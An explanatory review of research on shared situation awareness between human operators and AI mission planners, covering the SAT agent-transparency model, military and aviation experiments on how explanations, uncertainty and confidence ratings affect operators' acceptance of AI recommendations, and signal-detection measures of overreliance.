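# Shared situation awareness between human operators and AI planners during missions

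## Situation awareness, and what it means for a person and an AI to share it

Shared situation awareness is the degree to which team members have the same understanding of what they all need to know. The idea comes from research on aircrews, military staffs and other human teams, and researchers now apply it to teams that include software. In one such team, a human operator directs a mission and has final authority over its plan, while an AI planner proposes plans or changes to them using search, numerical optimisation or a language model. A typical mission uses several uncrewed aircraft and ground vehicles to defend a base or scout a route. The operator and the planner each have their own incomplete understanding of events. If they differ on something important, the operator may approve a plan for a situation that no longer exists, or reject a sound one.

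### Awareness of a situation

In 1988 the human factors researcher Mica Endsley defined situation awareness (SA) as having three levels: perception of "the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space", comprehension of their meaning, and projection of "their status in the near future". Most articles on SA use this definition, according to *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023). *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare* (Endsley and Jones, 1997) gives a looser version, "knowing what is going on". For a military force, that means knowing the disposition, actions and intentions of both sides, and the ground they are fighting over.

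*Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019), from the US Army Research Laboratory, illustrates the three levels with a hypothetical planner that assigns a ground robot to watch a bridge. The robot falls behind schedule just as the surveillance becomes more urgent. For the operator, perception is seeing the robot's position on the map and the time on the clock. Comprehension is recognizing that the robot is late and that the delay now matters. Projection is expecting that, at this speed, the bridge will go unwatched for, say, another forty minutes.

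Each level builds on the one below, so an operator who never looks at the robot's position cannot work out that it is late. Higher levels also influence lower ones, as Gao and colleagues point out. Someone who expects a delay, for example, will check the robot more often. *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022), a chapter by an expert committee of the US National Academies, cites a review by Endsley that found 47 studies in which SA predicted performance. That count doesn't show how many studies looked for a link and found none.

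People also explain and predict events with mental models. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a literature review, distinguishes mental models from SA by how long they last. A mental model sits in long-term memory, and a person can "run" it to make predictions about any situation it covers. SA belongs to one situation and comes from applying the model to what the person perceives there. For example, an operator's mental model might include the fact that tracked robots slow down on wet ground, while their SA includes the fact that this robot is on wet ground now. Mental models are simplifications and can be useful even when they are wrong. The review cites design researcher Donald Norman's example of people who clear a calculator many more times than they need to. But an operator with a faulty model of the planner can predict the planner's next move badly even while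 watching the screen attentively.

An operator's mental model of a current AI system can also go out of date. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) discusses agentic systems, meaning AI that plans and acts over many steps. A software update, a changed instruction or access to a new tool can alter how such a system behaves from one session to the next, sometimes without the user noticing. What the operator learned about the planner in training may then no longer be true.

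### Team awareness and shared awareness

The National Academies committee takes its two team-level definitions from Endsley's work. A team has good *team SA* to the degree that "every team member has the SA required for his or her responsibilities". If the person who needs a fact lacks it, team SA suffers even if a colleague has it. *Shared SA* is narrower. It is the degree to which teammates have the same awareness of the requirements they have in common, meaning the things they each must know to do their jobs.

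An air operations officer and an army officer both need to know that a storm is coming and when, but they can leave its effects on flight patterns to the first and its effects on troop positions and supply vehicles to the second. In *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams*, a study of a military rescue exercise, Saner, Bolstad and colleagues (2009) write that overlap in any two team members' awareness matters only where their tasks have the same requirements. An operator therefore need not follow every calculation behind the AI planner's route. Some researchers go further and argue that teammates need only compatible views, even where their tasks overlap.

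Two teammates can also share a mistake. Saner and colleagues give the example of two people whose accounts of a situation contain the same false item. Earlier work had counted such cases as shared but inaccurate SA. Saner and colleagues count SA as shared only if it is also correct, which seems the better rule for an operator and a planner. If both rely on the same faulty position report, they will agree completely on the wrong position.

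### What an AI planner does

The US Department of Defense funded IMPACT, a research planner for mixed groups of uncrewed vehicles. It shows the usual sequence. As Barnes and colleagues describe it, the operator first calls a "play", a template for a type of mission, and sets priorities such as timeliness or the choice of sensors and weapons. The software generates candidate plans, or courses of action, optimised for those priorities, and a display shows how each compares with what the operator asked for. The operator then picks a plan, changes it, or adjusts the priorities and has the software compute again. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018), which reports a related laboratory study, calls the software the "planner" and the person the "decider".

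The planner in this arrangement receives a general outline of the mission and a set of weighted criteria. The optimisation leaves out anything the operator cares about but has not expressed in the outline or criteria, unless the designers built it in. A plan can therefore score best on every stated criterion and still be wrong for the mission.

"Awareness" in such a system means information that the software tracks. The National Academies committee specifies in a footnote that it uses AI self-awareness to mean only a system's ability to track its own performance and capabilities, without implying any form of consciousness. Microsoft researchers Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) similarly use "understanding" in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* to mean the representations an agent maintains and the actions it produces.

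Lou and colleagues offer a working definition of AI awareness that follows Endsley's three levels. The first level consists of encoded cues about the task and the person, such as the robot's coordinates and the operator's priority settings. The second is an internal model of the task, together with an inference about what the person intends. The third consists of projections of future states and of the trade-offs between objectives. All of this is hard to check from outside. The output of older, narrower systems was a reasonable guide to whether person and machine had diverged, but Lou and colleagues argue that the fluent output of a generative system can hide a deep difference between how it and the person represent the task.

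### Why the two pictures differ

People and AI systems have different sensors and sources, as the National Academies committee notes, so they start from different information. An AI planner might receive position reports and sensor readings as streams of numbers, while the operator sees some of them on a map, listens to the radio and talks to the person at the next desk.

People and AI planners also represent information differently. Barnes and colleagues warn that human teams are only a metaphor for human–AI teams. In their account, a planner's model of the world consists of formal structures such as if–then rules, probabilities and optimisation algorithms. Its answers are exact, but they are only as good as the fit between the formalism and the problem, and the software has limited knowledge of the real world. People reason with rules of thumb, emotion and imagery as well as logic. This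 makes them broader and more flexible, but they can get things wrong even with all the right information. Newer AI widens the gap. Lou and colleagues contrast human mental models, which are usually symbolic or take the form of a story, with AI representations that are spread across very large arrays of numbers. Comparing the two requires some method of translation.

The operator and the planner also each have information that the other lacks. Chen and colleagues describe a planner that builds a plan around three constraints. The operator knows from intelligence reports, which the software cannot access, that one of the three no longer matters. If the planner shows its reasoning, the operator can tell it to drop that constraint, but if it shows only the finished plan, the operator may never realise that the plan could be better. The planner, in turn, has usually compared options that the operator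 never sees.

A person and an AI can agree on all the facts and still expect different futures, because they may look different distances ahead or weigh speed and risk differently. Lou and colleagues use the term *projection congruence* for the degree to which the two anticipate similar futures and give competing objectives similar weight.

Giving both sides the same data would fix only some of this. Lindley and colleagues argue that shared access to information does not guarantee a shared basis for action, because a goal or plan can stay unchanged in a file while its significance for the work changes. Their evidence, which they present as illustrative, comes from two qualitative studies of research teams and their own experience working with agents. Still, the problem should be at least as bad on a mission, where circumstances can change in minutes.

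### What each side must keep current

The National Academies committee holds that people and AI systems both need up-to-date models of the world, the task, their teammates and themselves. Applied to the bridge mission, the list might look like this:

| | The operator follows | The planner tracks |
|---|---|---|
| World | Activity near the bridge, weather, new intelligence | Vehicle positions, sensor readings, blocked routes |
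| Task | Which vehicle has which job, and whether the bridge is still a priority | Current goals, assignments, progress against the schedule |
| Teammate | How reliable the planner is in these conditions | Whether the operator is overloaded or has stopped responding |
| Self | Own fatigue, workload and gaps in training | Own limits, and how much confidence its output deserves |

The task is on the list because roles can now shift during a mission. When the division of labour was fixed, people could learn it once and keep it in a stable mental model. If a planner may take over a job when the operator is busy and hand it back later, both have to keep track of who is doing what. The entries for teammate and self also support these handovers. A planner that can detect its own limits can alert the operator to step in, and an operator who notices fatigue can hand work to the planner.

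These models also need to be compatible across the team. If the operator thinks the planner is dependable in fog but the planner's confidence estimate for fog is low, one of the two assessments is wrong, and it would be better to find out before the team encounters fog.

Gao and colleagues criticise the committee's list for covering only the human side. That seems unfair, since the chapter assigns the same kinds of model to AI systems. But the committee was much less sure of the models' value for AI systems. Its open research questions include whether an AI system's awareness of the operator's state improves its performance, and whether awareness of its own limits improves coordination.

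### Mutual awareness

An operator and a planner can agree on the position of every vehicle and still fail to predict each other's actions. Suppose both have registered that a robot is late. The operator accepts the delay because staying hidden matters more than arriving on time. The planner weights timeliness heavily and sends the robot across open ground. Their situation awareness matched, but the operator did not know what the planner was optimising for, and the planner had no record of the operator's priorities.

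*Mutual situation awareness* consists of shared awareness of the mission plus each side's awareness of the other's objectives, reasoning and expected outcomes. In planning with AI, the idea comes largely from Chen and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory. In 2014 they published the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which describes what an agent should reveal to a person, and in 2018 they extended it to cover what the person should reveal to the agent. They argued that a person could not intervene effectively without knowing the agent's plan, projected goal and reasoning, and that the agent could not optimise a plan without knowing the person's intent, constraints and overall objective.

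Barnes and colleagues extended the argument to missions that change as they unfold. They wrote that the exchange between operator and agent has to be iterative, "requiring mutual SA of the mission objectives, reasoning, and expected outcomes". In their bridge example, the operator can either raise the importance of timeliness and assess the revised plan, or suggest redirecting an uncrewed aircraft and let the planner work out the implications. Information passes both ways in either case, with the human as the senior partner.

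The experiments behind this design argument had tested only part of it, since they varied only what the agent showed the person. Chen and colleagues left open how much it would help if the person also gave the agent information, and Barnes and colleagues conceded that each trial was "a frozen slice of time", unconnected to the trials before it. Seven years later, Lindley and colleagues still describe explanation as often one-sided, with the person learning about the AI while the AI maintains no model of the person. Lou and colleagues report that agentic systems now encode a user's preferences and infer intent, but an inferred preference may differ from what the operator would have stated.

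## What the AI planner shows the operator: plan, reasoning and expected outcome

Under the Army Research Laboratory's SAT model, an AI planner should show its operator its plan, its reasoning and the outcome it predicts. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed the model in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* as a guide for display designers. They defined transparency as how well an interface lets an operator understand an agent's "intent, performance, future plans, and reasoning process". By that definition, a planner whose screen shows only a route is not transparent, even if its code is simple and well documented.

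The model combines three earlier ideas. Its structure comes from Endsley's levels of situation awareness. Its account of an agent's information about the world, its goals and the actions it has chosen comes from the Beliefs, Desires, Intentions framework, a way of building software agents. The third idea is John Lee's proposal that displays should show a machine's purpose, process and performance. For an uncrewed ground vehicle, the purpose might be to detect threats along a route. The process is how the software does this, for instance whether it only monitors an area or also identifies threats. Performance includes known weaknesses, such as poor reliability on certain terrain.

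### Three levels, three questions

At level 1, the planner shows its current state, goals and proposed actions. At level 2, it shows its reasoning, including the constraints and affordances it considered. (An affordance is a feature of the surroundings that makes an action possible or easier, such as a ridge that provides cover.) At level 3, it shows the predicted consequences, the likelihood of success or failure, and any uncertainty in those predictions. *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, 2022) describes the levels more simply as what the agent is doing, why, and what it will do next.

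In the example of the late robot and the unwatched bridge, suppose the planner recommends sending an uncrewed aircraft to cover the gap. Its message might read like this:

| Level | The operator's question | The planner's message |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | What is the planner proposing? | Send Aircraft 2 to watch the bridge until Robot 1 arrives. Aircraft 2 is now at the north fence. |
| 2. Reasoning | Why this plan? | Robot 1 is 25 minutes behind schedule, and timeliness is your top priority. Aircraft 1 is closer but has no night camera. |
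| 3. Outcome | What will happen if I approve it? | Aircraft 2 should arrive in 6 minutes and can stay for 40. There is an 80% chance that Robot 1 will arrive before it has to leave. The wind data are an hour old, so these times may change. |

Each level lets the operator catch a different kind of mistake. The first message is enough to catch the mistake if the operator knows that another unit needs Aircraft 2. The second might reveal that the planner's priorities are out of date because a patrol near the bridge has since made staying hidden more important than arriving on time. The third shows the risk, and the operator may not want to accept a one-in-five chance of leaving the bridge unwatched, even if the planner has its facts and priorities right.

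An explanation's wording matters as well as its level. Daronnat et al. distinguish descriptive explanations, which inform a person's decision, from prescriptive ones, which guide the person toward a particular choice. The messages in the table are descriptive, but adding "approve this plan now" to any of them would make it prescriptive.

Chen and colleagues wrote that the SAT levels, unlike Endsley's, may not build on one another. They are "simply different aspects" of an agent, and an operator may not always need all three. When time is short, the proposed action and its predicted outcome may be enough. An operator with thirty seconds to decide could approve the aircraft after reading only the first and third messages, but would miss the outdated priority.

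*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* calls the three levels independent, which is true of the display, since a designer can include one level and leave out another. Inside the planner, the levels depend on one another, because a new plan has new reasons and new consequences. The article introduces a "dynamic" version of the model to represent these links.

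### Choosing between two plans

The first experiments tested whether this information helped people decide when to follow a planner. Chen and colleagues had classified the possible decisions with signal detection theory, a standard method of scoring judgements. Accepting a correct recommendation is a hit, and overriding it is a miss. Accepting a wrong recommendation is a false alarm, and replacing it with a better plan is a correct rejection. The operator may also override a wrong recommendation but make the wrong change. A good display should increase both hits and correct rejections, whereas one that only made people more willing to agree would increase hits and false alarms.

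Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, had college students act as an operator directing two uncrewed aircraft, two uncrewed ground vehicles and two uncrewed boats. For each mission, the planner recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. In three out of eight missions, the first choice was wrong because the planner lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. A participant who always took the first choice would have been right 62.5% of the time. To do better, participants had to compare what they knew with the information the planner had used.

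Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first gave only basic information about the plans. The second added the planner's reasoning, and the third added predictions and their uncertainty. The displays used text, the appearance of the vehicles on the map and a pie chart to show the information. Participants performed best with the third display, accepting more of the correct recommendations and rejecting more of the wrong ones. They took no longer to respond than with the basic display, and their workload did not increase.

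The lack of any drawback is surprising, because Chen and colleagues had expected extra information to increase workload by giving operators more to read. They did suggest that software could offset some of this by calculating the chances of success for operators. Perhaps the fuller display saved participants about as much mental work as it added. However, the 2018 article cites an experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which people used an automated classifier to identify targets. Information about the accuracy and uncertainty of its sensors improved their decisions, but also slowed them down and raised their workload.

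In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with a base-defence task and a revised display. They moved most of the explanatory information to a panel below the map, where it appeared as text and sliding bars. They also separated uncertainty from the other predictions, so the first version of the display now showed the plan and reasoning, the second added predictions and the third added uncertainty.

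Participants again made the best decisions with the fullest display, again with no increase in workload, but this time they responded more slowly. The significant differences in accuracy and speed were between the fullest display and the one showing only the plan and reasoning. The experiment therefore supports showing predictions and uncertainty together, but it does not establish how much the uncertainty information contributed on its own. The delay matters little when an operator is planning a patrol for the next morning, but it could have serious consequences when a vehicle is already under fire.

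Participants also reported more trust in the planner when the display showed more information. Raising trust was not the aim of the original model. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2014 that they did not expect trust to rise with transparency, because operators who learn that a planner is unreliable should trust it less. That reasoning would seem to apply to a planner that is wrong in three missions out of eight.

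Barnes and colleagues suggest that operators found an imperfect but transparent agent useful because they could tell what its limits were. Participants' decisions fit this explanation, since they rejected more bad recommendations even as they reported more trust. The trust ratings alone would be much less convincing, because people might simply prefer a more detailed display. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, found no further increase in trust when displays also showed uncertainty.

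### Testing awareness directly

Better decisions are only indirect evidence of better awareness. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, covered five early studies, only one of which had measured situation awareness. Results on trust and usability were inconsistent, and in some studies extra information made performance worse.

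The study that did measure awareness used the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. The robot plans only its own actions, such as moving forward, going around an obstacle or seeking cover. It weighs competing aims, such as saving time and conserving its resources, and predicts how each action will affect those resources. Its display uses icons that soldiers can read at a glance. Barnes and colleagues explain that the display is sparser than one for mission planning because soldiers on foot have to react immediately.

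An earlier Army experiment with the same robot had produced weak results. Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, randomly assigned 45 students to three displays, 15 to each:

- The first showed the condition of the robot's sensing, battery, mechanical parts and communications in green, yellow or red.
- The second added map zones that could hinder the robot, such as areas of shelling, radio jamming or difficult ground, and zones that could help it, such as smooth ground. These stood for the robot's reasoning.
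- The third added the condition that the robot expected to be in at the end of the route, and varied the opacity of the zones to show which were uncertain.

Participants watched the robot travel through six scenarios and answered eight awareness questions 18 times each. The main comparison used the four questions that all three groups could answer. The groups differed when these questions were tested together (p = 0.014), but not on any single question. Average scores were almost the same, at 78.2%, 78.4% and 76.0%, and the group with the fullest display scored lowest. A separate comparison of the second and third displays, using six questions, found no difference (p = 0.978).

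Boyce and colleagues report in their abstract that the awareness questions "failed to yield any significant differences", but in their results section they claim partial support for the hypothesis that awareness increases with transparency. The average scores are more consistent with the abstract.

The experiment was also poorly designed to detect a benefit. Boyce and colleagues left some questions out of the main comparison because the first display did not contain the answers, and those questions showed the largest gaps between groups. On why the robot's resources had dropped, the first group scored 31%, the second 86% and the third 79%. Some gap was inevitable because the first group could not see the hazard zones, but the other two groups' high scores indicate that people read the zones and connected them to what happened to the robot. None of the eight questions asked for a prediction,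 although predictions were the main addition to the third display.

In *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017) found a clearer effect. Participants watched a virtual environment for threats while keeping track of the robot. Each participant used four displays, in varying order. One showed basic information, and the others successively added reasoning, predictions and uncertainty. The awareness questions covered the robot's current state, the reasons for its actions and its future state.

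In the 2018 article, participants knew the robot's current state about equally well with every display. When the display included predictions, they understood the robot's reasons better than with the second display and predicted its future state better than with either of the first two. These effects were modest, with differences between displays accounting for 6% to 7% of the variation in scores. Showing uncertainty as well did not improve awareness further. Trust was highest with the third display, and workload did not differ between displays. Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues (2016), in *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member*, also reported no difference in workload.

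The result on understanding the robot's reasons does not fit the SAT model neatly. If each level of information supports the matching level of awareness, this understanding should have improved when the display added reasoning, but the reported improvement came when it added predictions. Perhaps the second display added little because the basic display already had an icon for the main influence on the robot's reasoning. Predictions can also help explain a decision. For example, someone who sees that the robot's battery will be nearly empty by the end of the route can work out why it chose the shorter way.

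This study does not show that operators can do without information about uncertainty. The SAT model treats uncertainty as part of prediction, but this display showed it as a halo around the icons for things the robot had detected nearby. Participants also had no controls for changing what the robot did, whereas in the experiments with two plans, doubt about a prediction could be a reason to choose the other plan.

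All four experiments added the levels in the same order. None tested the plan and its predicted outcome without the reasoning, the combination Chen and colleagues suggested for urgent decisions. The results show what people gained from adding information, but the experiments did not test the claim that the levels are independent.

### A planner for pilots

Schmitt, Roth and colleagues later measured pilots' situation awareness in *Experimental Validation of Pilot Situation Awareness Enhancement Through Transparency Design*, using a prototype mission planner from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich that helps a pilot plan for several vehicles. The system is mixed-initiative, which means the software can make its own proposals as well as respond to the pilot. A pilot who does not understand why the software has intervened may lose track of the plan, a risk that the two-plan experiments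 did not have.

Schmitt and colleagues used the SAT model to make those interventions easier to notice, understand and anticipate. In their 2018 paper, they reported that operators' situation awareness and performance improved in an experiment, but they found no change in trust ratings. This fits the original model better than the earlier increases in trust did, since the aim was to help operators judge the planner's proposals rather than trust it more.

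Two of the five authors came from the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida, which had produced the SAT model, so the study was not a fully independent test. A doctoral dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, evaluated transparency in collision-avoidance systems for ships and found effects on situation awareness and task performance but not on mental workload.

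### Missions that do not carry over

Barnes and colleagues acknowledged that each trial in the Army's SAT experiments was independent, so approving a bad plan in one mission had no effect on the conditions of the next. In a real operation, a bad plan would leave the vehicles in the wrong place with less fuel, and the planner's next proposal would have to account for both.

Independent trials also leave out much of the work of staying aware. Participants had to understand the plans in front of them, but they did not have to update what they had understood half an hour earlier. On a long mission, a correct explanation can become misleading as conditions change. Suppose the planner predicts at 14:00 that an aircraft can watch the bridge until 14:45. A headwind then drains its battery, and the planner changes its departure time to 14:35. An operator who remembers only the first message will expect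 ten more minutes of cover than there will be.

The Autonomous Squad Member scenarios did unfold over time, and one of Boyce and colleagues' questions asked when the robot's status had last changed. Participants answered it correctly 62% of the time on average, compared with 88% when asked to name the resources that were currently green. Some of that gap may come from one question being harder to guess than the other. But 62% was the lowest average among the five questions that every group could answer, and the displays with more information did not significantly improve it.

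## How much the planner should tell the operator, and when

An explanation can make an operator's decisions worse. Reading it takes time and attention that the operator may need for other tasks, and parts of it may be hard to interpret. It can also make a bad plan look well founded, so the operator approves it without checking. Most of the evidence for these effects, and for the benefits of transparency, comes from experiments in which people accept or reject a planner's recommendations.

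### A stated reason and an old report

RoboLeader is a software agent that plans routes for a group of robots on behalf of one human supervisor. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, had 60 people use it to guide a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city. Whenever the convoy neared a possible hazard, such as dense fog or heavy traffic, RoboLeader suggested a detour, and the participant either accepted it or kept to the original route. RoboLeader made 18 suggestions over three half-hour missions, and six were wrong.

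Participants could catch the wrong ones by reading messages from their commander, which might report that a hazard had cleared. But the same text feed carried messages for other units, and participants also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions about the mission.

Each participant saw one of three versions of RoboLeader's messages. The first only recommended the detour. The second also gave the reason for it, and the third added how old the report behind that reason was, such as one, four or six hours.

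People who got no reason accepted an average of 3.25 of the six wrong suggestions, close to the 3 expected by chance. The average was 1.14 with a reason, and 2.65 with both a reason and the age of the report.

The reason probably helped because participants then knew what to look for. Someone who reads that a detour avoids fog can check whether the commander has reported the fog clearing. The age of a report is harder to use, because fog reported four hours ago may or may not have lifted. Wright and colleagues attribute the extra mistakes to this kind of ambiguity, which they think encouraged people to go along with the agent.

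They also suggest that the fullest messages began to overwhelm people, but their data offer little support for this, since overall workload ratings did not differ reliably between the groups. If anything, participants who saw the age of the report described less time pressure and frustration than those who saw only the reason.

Questionnaires would have been a poor guide to the best version. The participants who saw only the reason accepted the fewest bad detours, yet they gave RoboLeader the lowest average ratings for trust and usability, perhaps because they had caught more of its mistakes. Participants also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Twelve got all 18 decisions right, and six of those had seen the age of the reports.

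In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues gave participants information about hazards on the detour as well as on the original route. The agent's reasons now had little effect on how often participants accepted bad suggestions, and differences between individuals mattered more. As before, adding the age of the report seemed to lower performance. An operator who can compare both routes unaided needs the agent's reasons less, so how much a planner should explain depends partly on what else the operator can see.

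### A suggestion that comes too early

A recommendation can also do harm by arriving before the operator has looked at the situation. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to change an aircraft's route in flight because of storms and other problems. The pilots had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying behind them. Ten used each of three versions of a planning tool:

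- In the most basic version, the pilot sketched possible routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes for each.
- The next version could also search for the shortest route within limits that the pilot set, such as no more than light turbulence.
- The most automated version did all this and also proposed a route as soon as each case opened, using its own default limits of no turbulence and no rain or snow.

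Layton and colleagues designed one of the four cases so that the software would produce a poor route, because it treated weather forecasts as certain. Pilots know that forecasts can be wrong, and all of them could examine the weather data and sketch a better route. The researchers wanted to find out whether pilots who saw the computer's route at the start would fail to use that knowledge.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, appears to describe the same experiment. It reports that one of the designs led four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. Each design had only ten pilots, so that ratio could mean four pilots against one.

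*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, a later article by the same researchers, covers 27 airline dispatchers as well as 30 pilots and attributes the problem to timing. A suggestion that appears while people are early in their own evaluation can change both how they assess the situation and how they compare the options. If a pilot adopts the computer's mistaken view of a storm, the two agree, but Saner and colleagues do not count that agreement as shared awareness.

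A planner could hold back its recommendation until the operator has studied the map, but this takes time, and an operator directing six vehicles may not have any to spare.

### Measuring judgement and agreement

The hits and false alarms of signal detection theory also let researchers measure how much an explanation improves an operator's judgement and how much it merely encourages agreement. *H* is the hit rate, the share of correct recommendations that the operator accepts, and *F* is the false-alarm rate, the share of wrong ones that the operator accepts. The share of wrong recommendations that the operator catches is therefore 1 − *F*. Two formulas combine these rates:

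*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −[z(*H*) + z(*F*)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well the operator tells good advice from bad, and is zero for someone who accepts both equally often. Bias, *c*, is negative if the operator leans toward accepting advice and positive if the operator leans toward rejecting it.

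Suppose a planner makes 100 recommendations, of which 75 are right. With a plain display, an operator accepts 60 of the 75 good plans and 10 of the 25 bad ones, so *H* is 0.80 and *F* is 0.40. That gives a *d′* of 1.09 and a *c* of −0.29. With a fuller display, the operator accepts 69 good plans and still accepts 10 bad ones. *H* rises to 0.92 and *F* stays at 0.40, so *d′* rises to 1.66 and *c* falls to −0.58. The operator now makes 84 correct decisions instead of 75, but all of the improvement comes from accepting more good plans. A higher *d′* alone therefore does not show that an operator has become better at spotting bad advice.

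A lean toward acceptance can be appropriate. If the planner is right three times out of four and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the best value of *c* is ln(1/3)/*d′*, which is about −0.66 when *d′* is 1.66. By that standard, the operator with the fuller display is slightly too sceptical. But approving a bad plan can be more harmful than rejecting a good one. Rejecting a good patrol route might cause a ten-minute delay, while approving a bad one might lead to the loss of a vehicle. If approving a bad plan is three times as harmful, the best value is zero, and the same operator is much too willing to agree.

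Applied to the group averages from the first RoboLeader experiment, the formulas give these approximate results:

| RoboLeader's message | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 0.93 | 0.54 | 1.4 | −0.8 |
| Suggestion and reason | 0.91 | 0.19 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of report | 0.94 | 0.44 | 1.7 | −0.7 |

Giving people the planner's reason hardly changed how many good suggestions they accepted, but it helped them catch more bad ones and removed most of their tendency to agree. Adding the age of the report brought nearly all of that tendency back.

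### Explanations that people do not check

Experiments at the University of Western Australia produced a pattern much closer to the invented example. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 undergraduates each completed 200 missions, choosing which of two uncrewed vehicles to send based on travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. The importance of these factors changed from mission to mission, and rain or other conditions along the way altered some of the figures. A program called the Recommender proposed one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Participants had 25 seconds to accept its choice or pick the other vehicle.

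For half of the missions, the display showed little of the Recommender's reasoning beyond the importance it gave to each factor. For the other half, bar charts showed how it had calculated each score and which conditions it had included, so its mistakes were visible. If the Recommender had left out the rain, the chart had no rain symbol, and if it had used the wrong value for the rain's effect, that value appeared in the chart. Some correct recommendations also came with a harmless mistake, so participants had to work out whether an error changed the answer.

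With the bar charts, participants accepted 91% of the correct recommendations, compared with 85–87% without them. But they caught 73% of the wrong ones with the charts and 72% without, so they missed about seven of the 25 wrong recommendations in each set of 100 missions with either display. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that, among participants who saw no confidence ratings, *d′* rose from 1.79 to 2.18 and *c* shifted from −0.23 to −0.40.

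Participants also decided up to about a second faster with the charts, reported slightly less workload and trusted the Recommender more. Stowers and colleagues had found that their fullest display slowed people down, so a display's effect on decision time evidently depends on its design. The faster decisions here are not entirely reassuring, because participants had more to check with the charts but caught no more mistakes.

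Participants practised on 20 missions without help before the main ones and chose the right vehicle 82% to 84% of the time. Combining the rates for good and bad advice gives overall accuracy of 82% to 83% with the plainer display and about 86.5% with the charts. Practice is not a fair comparison with the main task, but the figures suggest that advice with little explanation saved people time without making their choices more accurate.

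The 2024 article also cites a less favourable 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues. More transparency made participants more inclined to agree with the software, less likely to catch its mistakes, and worse at telling good advice from bad. Mercado and colleagues, by contrast, had found that people accepted more good plans and rejected more bad ones.

Such differences may arise because people examine a planner's reasoning when they expect to find something wrong with it. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024) compared two levels of explanation for a more reliable and a less reliable version of the Recommender. The fuller explanation helped people reject bad advice from the less reliable version, but it did not reduce their overreliance on the more reliable one. If this holds on real missions,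 operators will be least likely to notice mistakes made by the most reliable planners.

The 2024 experiment tested a way to direct attention to the riskier recommendations. About half of the participants also saw the Recommender's confidence rating for each one. They learned in training that "highly confident" meant 90% confidence and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. The lower rating should have prompted them to look more closely at the charts.

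Showing these ratings did not change overall accuracy. Participants used them, catching 74% of the wrong recommendations with the lower rating but only 64% of those with the higher one. They also accepted more of the correct recommendations when confidence was high, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The bar charts did not change this pattern.

Confidence ratings may work better when they separate good advice from bad more sharply. The article contrasts its result with a study by McGuirl and Sarter of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, in which ratings did reduce overreliance. In that study, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by rejecting all of it.

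The planner can also show information without recommending a choice. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), also from the University of Western Australia, varied the amount of information and the presence of a recommendation separately. Without a recommendation, participants were better at judging whether the system's information was accurate, but they took longer to decide and chose the wrong vehicle more often. Extra information significantly improved their choices only when it came with a recommendation.

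### Army pilots and adaptive automation

In the US Army report *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) advise against showing pilots this kind of information continuously during demanding operations. In their experiment, 24 Army pilots, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours, did four jobs at once on a desktop simulator: responding to warning lights, setting radio frequencies, keeping a moving circle on a target and managing fuel levels. The software estimated their workload from the tasks in progress. When the estimate was too high, it either offered to take over a job or took it over without asking. The pilots did not plan missions or compare courses of action, so the results apply only indirectly to an AI planner.

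Each pilot worked for ten minutes under each of four conditions. The transparent display had a panel with the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the software would act, while the opaque display had only the automation switches. With voluntary handovers, a switch changed colour to suggest that the pilot give up a job or take one back. With forced handovers, the software made the change itself. During each session, the simulation froze and asked the pilots about the situation. Their average scores for comprehension and projection, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

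| Condition | Comprehension | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque, forced | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Opaque, voluntary | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Transparent, forced | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Transparent, voluntary | 0.82 | 0.54 |

Vogl and colleagues conclude that opaque displays produced better comprehension and projection. The scores support the claim about comprehension, but projection was much better with the transparent display. The mistake seems to come from a combined measure of awareness on which the opaque conditions scored higher. Projection had a negative weight in that measure, so worse projection raised the score.

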